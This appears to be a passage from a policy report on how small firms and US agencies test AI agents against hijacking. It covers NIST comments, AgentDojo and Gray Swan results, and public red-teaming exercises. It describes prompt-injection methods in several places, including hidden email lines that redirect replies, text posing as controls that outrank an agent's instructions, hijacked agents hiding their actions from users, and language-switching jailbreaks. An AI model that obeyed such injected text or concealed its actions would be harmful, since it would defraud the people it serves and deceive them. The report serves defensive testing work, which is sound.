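Banking trade groups made the request that would be most useful to a small firm. The American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute wanted voluntary guidance that is not tied to one technology, but with practical examples and sample methods for checking that an agent is secure, Cybersecurity Dive reported. For their own industry, they asked for reference material on how an agent should deal safely with the other party to a transaction. The trade groups also recommended reference implementations, which are working sample systems that a firm can copy. TechNet, by contrast, leaned toward guidelines that define the performance an agent must reach.

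A company with security engineers may prefer the statement of performance, because its engineers can turn it into a design and the statement will not go out of date quickly. If the owner of the refund firm were told to limit an agent's authority in proportion to risk, they would agree and then do nothing, because they would not know how. But within a week the firm could install thirty lines of sample code that compare a refund with the original order.

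Worked designs go out of date, and they can favor the company whose design NIST picks. TechNet touched on the second problem when it asked for agent-identification systems that work together, so that new companies are not locked out. A worked design also suits only one kind of agent. Cognition AI, which makes the coding agent Devin, urged NIST to recommend running agents in virtual machines instead of containers, a lighter form of isolation in which programs share the core of one operating system. That is sensible advice for an agent that writes and runs its own code, but the refund agent runs no code of its own, so its owner would gain little from it.

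The banks' wording suggests a reasonable compromise of short principles and one worked example for each common kind of agent. The examples would need safe default settings. Hayum and colleagues expect most users to skip security measures that take manual effort, and a firm of ten people will probably do the same.

### The App Association's warning

ACT (2026), also known as the App Association, represents small and medium-sized software developers. Its comment is the one most directly about firms like the refund firm.

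ACT's central claim is that government programs exclude small businesses mainly through structures that "assume hyperscale capacity or extensive administrative resources", and seldom by an explicit rule. (Hyperscale refers to the size of the largest cloud companies.) A guideline might, for example, assume that a firm has someone to handle compliance, or that it can store and search every action its agents have ever taken. ACT asks CAISI to write for teams that have no compliance staff and no large security budget. As a warning, it cites a Reuters report that some small suppliers considered leaving the defense business because of the cost of the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification, a shortage of auditors and uncertainty about the rules.

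ACT also proposes basing what is asked of a firm on its agent's authority, meaning the actions the agent can take, how closely the firm has bounded its environment, and which passwords, tools and systems it can use. It argues that the model's name is a poor guide to risk because the same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. ACT wants CAISI to set a baseline that most developers can meet and reserve tougher expectations for agents with more authority or in higher-risk settings. It recommends publishing these as modular profiles with templates, rather than creating a parallel framework that small firms would have to learn on top of the existing ones.

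To judge a particular agent, ACT suggests looking at five things:

- what the agent can do in the outside world
- how bounded its environment is
- which privileges, tools and sensitive data it has
- who oversees its more consequential actions
- what documentation exists for safe use and for responding to incidents

This list is similar to the one by Hayum and colleagues, but half as long and easier to use. A think tank concerned with national security and a lobby for app developers have different reasons to care about agents, so their agreement that the agent's powers determine the risk is more convincing than agreement between two trade groups would be.

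ACT's comment has weaknesses as evidence. It gives no figures on how many of its members build agents, how many have been attacked, or what following a guideline would cost them. It says the usual obstacles for small firms are uncertainty, fragmented rules and high fixed costs, not unwillingness, as a trade group would be expected to say. But a firm that bears only part of the cost of a leak has a reason to be unwilling, which clearer guidance does not remove.

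ACT also wants CAISI to be careful about disclosure. Programs should not make firms reveal trade secrets, it argues, and publishing too much about an agent can create new security risks. Both points are fair when a small firm is disclosing. But small firms are also customers of the model developers, and would benefit from more disclosure by them. ACT did not answer CAISI's questions about what those developers should tell the firms that build on their models or about useful tools. It answered only questions on CAISI's short list.

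In its comment, the Frontier Model Forum names four concerns: agents that take harmful actions, agents that leak sensitive data, tampering with a model during training, and unsafe configuration. It calls prompt injection an unsolved weakness of language models and one of the industry's biggest challenges, so the refund firm should not expect its supplier to remove the weakness soon. But the refund firm itself would be responsible for many of the mistakes the Forum counts as unsafe configuration, which include deploying agents without strong authentication and using them beyond their intended purpose. The Forum warns that such mistakes can turn a small manipulation of the model into a wider breach.

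The Forum's proposed remedies are mostly research, along with evaluation frameworks and tests in highly realistic copies of working systems. It does not discuss who could afford to run such tests. However, its request for general guidance on how to build and run an agent evaluation would help small firms directly. ACT mentions testing only in passing, alongside documentation, and does not ask for grants or a testing service for its members. Neither group asked CAISI to tell small developers which test to run first.

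### The guidance that followed

CAISI announced its next step on February 17, 2026, almost three weeks before the comment deadline, in NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The initiative supports industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies, and it encourages open-source protocols, the shared technical rules for how agents communicate with each other and with other software. It also funds or conducts research on the security and identity of agents. NIST promised guidelines in the months ahead, and CAISI planned listening sessions, starting in April, on what keeps particular industries from adopting AI.

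This program is mainly meant to make agents work together and encourage their adoption. A common protocol might eventually make the refund agent safer, but the announcement contains no advice on testing.

Later, in August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in the same NIST series, followed in October. The refund firm has an identity problem, since its agent's single database password opens every customer's record. The incident practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October mostly concern the training and evaluation of highly capable agents.

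The publication most closely related to red teaming is Special Publication 2400-102, a draft taxonomy of attacks that NIST released on November 9, 2026. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), revises the catalog of attacks and defenses that NIST first published in 2024, under the same title but in a new series. Its five authors come from NIST, Northeastern University, the voice-AI company ElevenLabs and the UK AI Security Institute. The new edition concentrates on attacks against agents and indexes them separately, according to NIST's bulletin (2026). Comments are open until December 18.

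The taxonomy arranges attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Two testers can cite the same entry and know they mean the same attack, and a public database of vulnerabilities would need labels of this kind. But a small firm cannot tell from the taxonomy what to test first, because that depends on what the firm's agent can do, and no general catalog of attacks can contain that information. NIST describes the document as groundwork for other standards and "future practice guides", and the refund firm needs those practice guides.

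NIST has experience writing for very small firms. A week before the taxonomy, it released the final version of a general cybersecurity guide for businesses with no employees except their owners. According to NIST's *Just Published* (2026), these make up 81.9% of the country's 34.8 million small businesses, or about 28.5 million. The guide includes templates, editable worksheets and three fictional example businesses. NIST's *Self-Employed?* (2026) explains that the guide uses the agency's broad Cybersecurity Framework to help owners choose and prioritize the actions that would help them most. ACT had asked for nearly the same kind of guidance on agents.

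Australia already has more suitable guidance. Dynamic Business' *Six operational guardrails every business needs before handing tasks to AI agents* presents government guidance on agents for businesses that have no dedicated AI team. The article reports that almost no small businesses there use agents yet, so it is too early to know whether the guidance helps. Still, the guidance shows that a government can write for these businesses before most of them have a problem with agents.

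### What usable guidance would tell the refund firm

A practice guide for small developers could be short. The sketch below draws on ACT's five factors and the longer list by Hayum and colleagues. It follows the order in which a programmer would work: listing what the agent can do, ranking the damage it could cause, testing the worst paths, and retesting after changes.

The list should record what the code permits, because that can be far more than the model's instructions allow. The refund firm tells its model never to pay more than the order cost, but its refund function accepts any amount, so the firm should list the power as "refund any amount to any card". The firm also notes who can influence each power, which for every power of the refund agent is anyone with an email address.

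| What the code lets the agent do | Worst result of a hostile email | Can the firm undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read any customer's record and send a reply | Many customers' addresses reach a stranger | No |
| Refund any amount to any card | $900 lost, again and again until someone notices | Seldom |
| Make promises in a reply | The shop honors a refund it did not owe, or annoys a customer | Mostly |

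Ranking by damage is better than ranking by likelihood here, because the firm has no data on likelihood and an attacker will look for the most rewarding path anyway. The firm should multiply the cost of one bad action by the number that could happen before anybody notices. If 50 fraudulent refunds of $900 each go through overnight while nobody is checking the payment account, the firm loses $45,000. A firm that counts only its own losses might still rank refunds first. Guidance should ask it to count harm to shoppers too, which puts the address leak first, because the firm can't retrieve an address once it has been emailed to a stranger.

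Before testing the agent, the firm should remove powers that the agent does not need. Otherwise, it would waste money testing for known flaws. Capping refunds at the order value, refunding only the original card and restricting each lookup to one customer are all small changes.

What remains needs two kinds of test, and separating them saves a lot of work. The firm can test limits written in ordinary code without involving the model. For example, a programmer can call the refund function directly, request $900 to a new card, and confirm that the function rejects the request. The code behaves the same way each time, so the firm can learn a lot from a few such checks per rule. Tests that run through the model need repetition because its behavior varies. For each of the worst paths, the firm might write ten hostile emails in different wordings and send each one five times.

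Hayum and colleagues give an example of a path that is easy to miss. A user asks an agent to reply to an email from Bob, and the developer has fixed the agent's steps in advance so that hostile text cannot add new ones. But the agent still takes Bob's address from the email, where a hidden line supplies the attacker's address and asks for the user's calendar. The agent follows its steps exactly and sends the reply to the attacker. Ordinary code can stop this by checking the address against a list the user has approved. For the refund firm, the code should allow replies only to the address on the order. NIST's taxonomy is more useful after the firm has tested the paths it thought of, when the firm could check the index of agent attacks for any it missed.

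The guide should also cover how to respond to the results. If even one of the 50 emails extracts an address, the firm should narrow the agent's access further or have a person approve the reply. If none succeeds, the true rate could still be about 6% (3 divided by 50), so a clean result is no reason to loosen the limits in the code. Real attackers also adapt to defenses. Hayum and colleagues cite a study in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against 12 defenses whose reported attack success rates in fixed tests were near zero.

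Hayum and colleagues warn that human approval gives only an illusion of oversight when an agent takes 50 actions and submits three for approval. The refund firm's approval screen should show the amount, card and recipient that the payment code will use, not the model's summary of what it is about to do.

The firm should keep its hostile emails and rerun them whenever it edits the standing instructions, adds a tool, opens a new channel such as text messages, or switches models. A monthly run would also catch some of the changes caused by provider model updates that the firm doesn't know about. The firm should add any real attack that gets through to the set, and record the date and model version of each run so it can see roughly when the agent started failing.

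## Government-run tests of whether AI agents can be hijacked

CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, have helped test the models on which AI agents are built, whereas a firm that sends hostile emails to its own agent learns about only one product. They began with a small experiment on one model and later took part in a public competition that covered 13 models. A private company, Gray Swan, hosted the competition, so "government-run" describes the experiment better.

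### An early test on AgentDojo

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the experiment. CAISI published it in January 2025, when the center was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Its staff used AgentDojo, an open-source benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) from researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo gives an agent imitation tools in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging app Slack and a bank.

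In every test, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the material the agent reads while doing it contains a second, malicious task. An agent that completes the malicious task counts as hijacked.

The agent ran on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in October 2024 and which was among the most resistant models tested on AgentDojo. The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks hijacked it 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and red teamers from the British institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the workspace tasks and tested them on held-out workspace tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

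Secondary accounts differ on what the 11% was. On CAISI's own page, one figure is for the best old attack and the other is for the best new attack, both against the same model. Neither is an average over many attacks. The difference is what the attackers gained by studying the model, which did not get weaker between the two tests.

Setting some tasks aside was good practice, because an attack tuned to one task may fail on all others. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, although they weren't written for travel bookings or bank transfers. This is bad news for the refund firm, because an attacker who has studied the model it rents may not need to know much about its product.

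CAISI also added malicious tasks that AgentDojo lacked, such as running a program from an untrusted address, stealing files in bulk and sending personalized phishing emails. It then examined five tasks separately, ranging from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but both the success rate and the damage varied widely between tasks. An average would likewise be of little use to the refund firm unless it knew whether the successful attacks produced silly promises or leaked addresses.

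The experiment tested only one model, which Anthropic has since replaced several times, and every bank and inbox in it was simulated. Its advice on how to test is now more useful than its numerical results.

### The arithmetic of trying again

CAISI repeated each of the five attacks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An attacker who sends 20 hostile emails, each with a 5% chance of success, therefore has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. With 25 emails, that chance rises to 72%.

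But the formula fits CAISI's own result badly. With *p* at 57%, the chance that all 25 tries fail is less than one in a billion, yet this happened a fifth of the time. This is probably mainly because the formula assumes the same success rate for every task. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of success on one task and no chance on another, for an average of 5%. After 25 tries, the chance that it has succeeded at least once is about 93% on the first task and zero on the second. The average is about 46%, well below the 72% the formula gives for a 5% success rate.

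Attempts on a single task are not independent either. A model that ignored a hostile email once will probably ignore the same email again, and a reworded version of the trick may fail for the same reason. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that many successful attacks can be one attack repeated. But an attacker who reads the agent's replies and changes approach can succeed more often than the formula predicts.

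Measurements on a later model show how far off the formula can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how often strong attacks succeeded in a Gray Swan benchmark.

| Attempts | Formula, with *p* = 4.7% | Measured on Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula is a fair guide to ten attempts here and a poor one to a hundred, although 63% is hardly comforting.

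Results also depend on the setting. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 hijacking attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, attackers succeeded on the first attempt 17.8% of the time and within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time.

The refund firm has some control over *k*. It can limit how many messages the agent accepts from one sender. It can also have a person check when the payment code rejects several strange requests in a day, because repeated attempts make an attacker easier to catch only if someone is looking for them.

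### The Gray Swan competition

The second test was much larger. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by trying to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts after removing duplicates. Of these, 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded, including at least one against every model.

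The 41 scenarios covered tool-calling agents, coding agents and agents that operate a computer through its screen. Each began partway through an ordinary task. The contestant controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email, and had to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In nearly all scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to give the user no sign of the action. In one example, a user asks which emails are urgent, and the hijacked agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary.

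That second requirement matters to small firms because they often judge an agent by what it reports. For example, a hijacked refund agent could truthfully tell the shop that it had handled a complaint about a kettle.

Attackers' success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 139 tries for an even chance of at least one success against Opus 4.5, and about 8 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite having the lowest rate per attempt, Opus 4.5 was hijacked in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, or 35%. Successes against each model continued at a roughly constant rate, so there was no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

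A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance to hijacking. Resistance correlated only weakly with scores on a hard science exam, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods matter more. So a firm can't assume that the most capable model it can afford is also the hardest to hijack.

Favoritism is an unlikely explanation for why Anthropic's models came out best, even though Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on its design. Contestants did not know which model they were attacking, and most models drew a similar number of attackers. Applying the rates to real life is a bigger problem. Dziemian and colleagues call them an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn, because contestants could see the agent's conversation and real attackers usually cannot. The organizers had also asked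 for extra filters to be switched off, which may have raised the rates. But the rates average over everyone who entered, and a few skilled people had an outsized influence on the results, so the average could easily be too low for an attacker with similar skill.

The American government played a modest part in the competition. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the center contributed to the analysis methods and will receive data from the competition. It plans to use the data to improve its own tests and advise on future competitions.

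### Attacks that carry over between models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two more. The results are relevant to whether one public discovery can help many firms.

Attacks transferred more readily from strong models to weak ones than the other way around. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an Alibaba model that is easy to hijack, worked on Opus 4.5, but 25% to 64% of them worked on other weak models. This is probably because attacks that get past strong training exploit something most models share, while crude ones work only on poorly trained models.

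Some attacks worked across different scenarios with almost no rewriting. One family of 63 nearly identical texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The attackers presented the hostile text as a set of controls that outranked the agent's normal instructions.

These figures probably overstate how easily attacks transfer between models, because contestants could find a trick on one model and then adapt it for others. The sample of 44 attacks is also small. Some attacks failed when the researchers reran them on a model they had previously hijacked, so success depends partly on chance.

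Even with those caveats, the results are a good argument for public testing of models. Because the strongest attacks carry over from one model to another, testers can use a single finding to warn firms that use many different models, and a criminal can reuse a single attack just as widely. A small firm gets little protection from picking an obscure model in the hope that nobody has attacked it.

### Tests of current agents

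Newer models resist old attacks much better. Gray Swan has turned the competition's attacks into a benchmark that it updates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, gives results for 1,804 attacks. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best of the other developers' models. The success rate against most of the rest was between 24% and 53%. Anthropic published this comparison with its rivals, but Gray Swan ran the tests.

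The same document reports a far worse result for Fable 5.1 in 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had trained on those scenarios against earlier Claude models, got 200 attempts at each and hijacked the model at least once in 31 of them. Detectors that Anthropic adds in many of its products reduced the number of scenarios with a successful hijacking to 18.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) shows the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks in agents from several developers. It tested seven agents on 1,024 web tasks, first with a fixed attack and then with up to 64 attempts that an attacker could revise. The table shows four of the agents. The last column counts only attacks meant to change something in an application, not those meant to distort the agent's answer.

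| Model | Fixed attack | Revised attacks | Revised attacks that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 83.5% |

GPT-5.5 has the lowest rate in the first column but more than twice Sonnet 5's rate in the second. A buyer who saw only the fixed test would have wrongly chosen GPT-5.5 over Sonnet 5. The last column is the most relevant to refunds because a payment changes something. A false promise in a reply counts as a distorted answer, which attackers obtained more easily from all four models.

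In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that an attack's success also depends on the attacker's ability. They used AI models to attack other models in 100 simulated scenarios. With 150 attempts per scenario, three smaller Gemini models never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked a copy of itself, it succeeded in 13 scenarios, and in 34 with up to 320 attempts. Against three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash), it succeeded in 99.

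Those numbers need some care because the researchers switched off the defenses that normally surround the Gemini models, and because the attacker's goal was a random, usually harmless action, which a model may be less likely to refuse than a theft. But it is worrying that the numbers depend on the attacker's ability, whatever their exact level. A model that passes today's test may fail when better attacking models become cheap, even if the product hasn't changed.

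An attack's success also depends on what the attacker asks for. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks that tell the agent to abandon the user's task with attacks that stay close to it, such as changing the starting time in an otherwise correct announcement. The second kind succeeded more often against all seven models tested. One model's developers had trained it specifically to resist injection. With three attempts per task, attacks telling it to abandon the task succeeded on 3.2% of language tasks, while attacks that asked for a plausible error succeeded on 36.7%.

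For the refund agent, an ordinary attack might be a demand to send $900 to a stranger. An attack closer to the agent's normal work might be a request to refund $90 on a $40 kettle, to the right customer and card. A firm that tests only the first kind could miss the second, although capping refunds at the order value would stop both.

### Why published tests lose value

Once a test is public, developers can train their models on it, either deliberately or because it ends up in the training data by accident. Attackers meanwhile switch to other methods, and the score stops measuring how well a model resists hijacking.

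AgentDojo is noticeably dated. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that the benchmark's built-in attacks now succeed in 4.1% of scenarios against Claude Haiku 5.5 and 10.4% against the open-weight Qwen3.6-35B. An earlier paper reported 30.7% for GPT-4o-mini, an older model, in a different setup.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reported that the attacks in a benchmark from an earlier Gray Swan contest succeeded nearly 100% of the time across all the agents tested. By August 2026, this benchmark too had been replaced by a newer one because Claude models resisted almost every attack in the old one, according to a Japanese news digest by TechFeed.

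A model's score may fall because the model has become harder to hijack, not because its developer trained on the test. The way to find out is to test it with new attacks. Results for Claude Opus 5 provide a rough check. In July, Anthropic reported that 15 attempts from the Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 2.0% of the time against the model. By September, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the figure for the same model was 4.8%. Part of the change may come from other differences in how the two tests were run. The July score therefore somewhat overstated the model's resistance, but the model kept most of that resistance against the new attacks. The automated attacks that adapt to their target suggest a much larger gap.

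Training on more attacks does not reliably solve the problem. Zorz reports research in which it left agents easier to hijack.

Organizers can slow the aging by keeping attacks secret, as Gray Swan mostly does. It published the software for its scenarios but not the attack texts. Each developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, while CAISI and the British institute received all the attacks. The public received 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models (those whose weights are not public).

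This is a sensible precaution, since a list of working attacks would immediately help criminals. But the published attacks are of little use to the refund firm, because it rents a closed model and these are the attacks that failed on closed models. If the firm ran all 95 and none succeeded, it might well feel reassured despite having learned almost nothing.

CAISI could ease this conflict by keeping the attacks private, running them on current models every few months and publishing only the scores, with the date and exact version of each model. It already has the data and staff to run such tests. Gray Swan hopes to update its benchmark quarterly and will evaluate models on the full set on request, but small firms need scores that someone else has already produced.

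### What a small firm gains

The most direct benefit is help in choosing a model. CAISI suggests that comparative tests can inform users about the risks of the models they might adopt, and differences as large as 0.5% against 8.5% are enough to matter in that choice. But rankings soon go out of date and do not always agree. Dziemian and colleagues published in March 2026, and by September Anthropic was comparing newer models. In July, Opus 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, with 2.0% against 5.9% after 15 attempts. In September, however, the automated attacker hijacked Opus 5 in 27 of its 40 coding scenarios and Sonnet 5 in only 7. For a small firm, narrow differences are not a useful guide, but large ones that recur are, such as the poor results of open-weight models both in the competition and in the tests by Kurakin and colleagues.

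The firm can also use CAISI's public version of the AgentDojo test set, which fixes bugs and adds CAISI's new tasks. The built-in attacks are out of date, but a programmer can still learn from the scenarios what a hijacking test looks like, and the firm could replace the simulated bank with its own refund tool.

The experiments' findings about common failures may be more useful than either, because they are free to apply. The refund firm should test hostile emails that ask for slightly wrong refunds as well as absurd ones. It should check the payment log rather than rely on the agent's account of what it did. If one wording succeeds, the firm should try it on everything else the agent has the power to do, since successful attacks often work on other tasks too.

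None of these tests includes the firm's own code. In a benchmark, a model counts as hijacked if it generates a request to send $900 to a new card, even if the firm's refund function would have rejected the request. A firm that limits refunds in code and uses a mediocre model is probably safer from large thefts than one that uses the most resistant model available and lets it pay any amount to any card.

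## Red-teaming exercises open to the public

Finding weaknesses in a firm's own code and instructions requires attacking the whole product, and a public exercise recruits volunteers to do this. Humane Intelligence (a nonprofit), SeedAI and AI Village ran an early one at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* calls it the first public red-teaming event for closed models. The testers were conference attendees, and they attacked models rather than finished products.

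A year later, Humane Intelligence and NIST opened an exercise to any adult living in the United States. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak et al., 2025) describes how it worked and proposes it as a model for other governments. Three co-authors list Humane Intelligence as an affiliation, so the paper is partly the organizers' own account.

### Spoilers, recipes and travel plans

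The exercise began online. Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (2024) reported the call for testers in August. The organizers sought lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as programmers, and 457 people enrolled, though one of them later put the number at over 500.

This stage was the red-teaming part of a NIST pilot called ARIA, for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI. Five organizations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Testers had three tasks:

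- get a television guide to reveal the plot beyond a set episode
- get a meal planner to suggest food that the user cannot eat
- get a travel planner to state falsehoods with confidence, such as a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu

These tasks stood in for more serious failures. In the instructions that NIST (2025) reprinted in its pilot report, spoilers represent private, proprietary or dangerous information. This let NIST use hundreds of strangers without showing them real secrets. But a leaked spoiler is weak evidence about more serious leaks, because developers train models much harder to withhold weapons instructions than the end of a TV series.

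Testers submitted each attack with the strategy behind it, and trained assessors decided whether it had worked. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) based the scoring on a written list of what each application must tell users and what it must withhold, so an application also fails if it refuses a harmless request. The refund firm should copy this rule, because an agent can most easily resist every attack by refusing every refund.

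NIST's annotators labeled 508 dialogues. When asked whether the application had broken its rules, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times. They found violations in 49 of the 267 judgments that NIST calls calibrated. Both sets of figures include scripted tests and ordinary use, so neither gives an attack success rate. The 111 undecided cases, 15% of the answers, show how hard scoring can be. A wrongful refund would be easier to judge because it appears in the payment log.

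NIST then combined the labels with testers' questionnaires into risk scores out of 10. For one travel planner, the assessors' labels came to 3.52 and the testers' answers to 2.24, which average to a red-teaming score of 2.88. The testers' answers include their opinion of how relevant the application's replies were. *Branching Out* (2025), a paper on this scoring method, warns against ranking models by the pilot scores because they do not yet account for measurement uncertainty. The scores are also of little use to developers, who would need to see the dialogues to know what to fix.

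### Two days in Arlington

The 30 highest scorers advanced to an in-person exercise in October 2024, at a conference on machine learning and information security in Arlington, Virginia. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes this exercise as part of NIST's ARIA program, though Kennedy and colleagues do not name its government partner.

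Four developers had applied to have their products red-teamed. According to The Decoder, the products were Meta's language model Llama, the AI modeling platform Anote, Synthesia's video avatar generator, and a security system from Robust Intelligence, which Cisco now owns. Two teams tried to trigger six kinds of problems taken from NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI. They also had to judge whether the guide's categories were useful for red teaming.

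According to The Decoder, about 40 people took part over two days and found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards. For example, Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Some of the guide's categories were reportedly too vague to be useful. One of the 30 finalists, a humanities PhD who wrote about the event in *Red Teaming 2*, was struck that developers now had to worry about people with that background.

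The testers' report never came out, as the same blog confirmed in *unofficial publication* (2025). The Decoder, citing WIRED, says unnamed sources familiar with the matter attributed this to a wish to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. Without the report, the public cannot tell how serious the 139 findings were or how many were variations on one technique.

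### What the developers received

*The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) describes the support NIST would provide to developers in the online pilot, including recruited testers, the testing platform, annotators, scoring and reports. NIST also promised participants all the evaluation data and planned to release anonymized dialogues to the public.

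In return, developers had to sign an agreement and connect their applications to NIST's system. They could not advertise that they had taken part or make claims about their results. This rule prevented misleading seals of approval, but it also stopped small firms from using the exercise to reassure customers, which is one of their main reasons to join.

The refund agent would not have fitted the pilot easily, because NIST accepted only text chat and the agent reads email. The firm would have had to build a chat version with fake customers and payments before letting hundreds of strangers attack it. Even then, testers typing into a chat box would not have tested the firm's main worry, which is instructions hidden in an email.

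Company representatives were present in Arlington, so they could learn about attacks directly, whatever happened to the report. Kennedy and colleagues argue that such exercises provide "meaningful red teaming support" to small and medium-sized firms. This is plausible, but they give no example of a small firm that repaired anything as a result, and Meta already has plenty of testers.

### How instructions change the findings

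Organizers' instructions influence what testers find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure this influence. It reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 of which used human testers. Some instructions only asked testers to make the AI behave badly, while others listed categories of harm with criteria for each.

The researchers then had an AI model rewrite the instructions from five real exercises to cover physical harm, psychological harm and harm to autonomy, each at three levels of detail, which produced 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, the levels ranged from the term "physical harm" alone, to loss of life, to steps for making the poison ricin.

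An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them against five downloadable models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Another AI model graded the results of the approximately 20,800 attacks that gave usable ones. The attacker, its method and the grader stayed the same throughout.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / in more detail / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
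| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Instructions with examples produced about 50% more successes than those without. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a definition may cause the model to refuse. But the examples and definitions were already in the original instructions, of which there were only five, so something else about those texts may explain the difference. The evidence on level of detail is better because the researchers deliberately varied the amount of detail, but the average effect was only about two percentage points.

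That average includes larger effects in both directions. Naming ricin cut the success rate against one well-guarded model, GLM-5.2, from 13.9% to 5.3%. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions had the highest success rate, 22.7%.

The kind of harm testers were told to look for affected their success rate nearly as much as the model they attacked. A typical change of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of model by about 1.31. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to roughly 20% and 21%, respectively. The kind of harm matters partly because some harms are easier to produce. Still, testers will probably find less of a harm if they aren't told to look for it.

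All of these attackers were AI models. Human volunteers may skim the instructions, or ignore them and follow their own curiosity, and the study cannot show how much that would change the results. The main patterns held when the researchers used a stronger model as the attacker.

### When the government writes the instructions

NIST's instructions for the online stage were fairly good by these standards. They stated a goal and gave examples, and NIST later published the instructions. NIST's *ARIA Red Teamer Orientation* also suggested tactics, such as fill-in-the-blank prompts for extracting spoilers. If many testers succeeded with these prompts, this would partly reflect the advice. NIST sensibly encouraged testers to go beyond the listed cases and asked them in a questionnaire whether they had produced any harm outside the scenario.

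A government's choice of categories can also be political. The Decoder reports that the Trump administration's AI action plan of July 2025 calls for removing terms such as "misinformation" and "climate change" from NIST's framework. If organizers based their instructions on the revised framework, testers would probably look less for misinformation and find less of it, which could be mistaken for an improvement in the products.

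Publishing the instructions with the results, as Feffer and colleagues recommend, would at least let readers notice this. Organizers could also give different groups different instructions. For the refund agent, they might ask one group to make it pay or reveal anything it should not, and give another group the same request with three worked examples. If only one group finds the address leak, the firm learns that its instructions may affect what testers find, as well as that the agent leaks addresses.

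### Volunteers, repairs and unpaid work

One criticism of public exercises is that volunteers are unlike real attackers, since a thief with money at stake would be more persistent. *ARIA AI “Red Team” Challenge* is a first-person account by an online participant who asked the travel planner for a cheap trip around the Aegean by mule and says they "didn't push too hard". The organizers named this person a leader in the competition.

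Many of the people who try to cheat an AI refund agent will be ordinary, aggrieved customers using email, and volunteers resemble them. Volunteers also bring knowledge that a ten-person firm lacks, such as fluency in Telugu. They are a poor substitute for organized criminals, who can run automated attacks for weeks.

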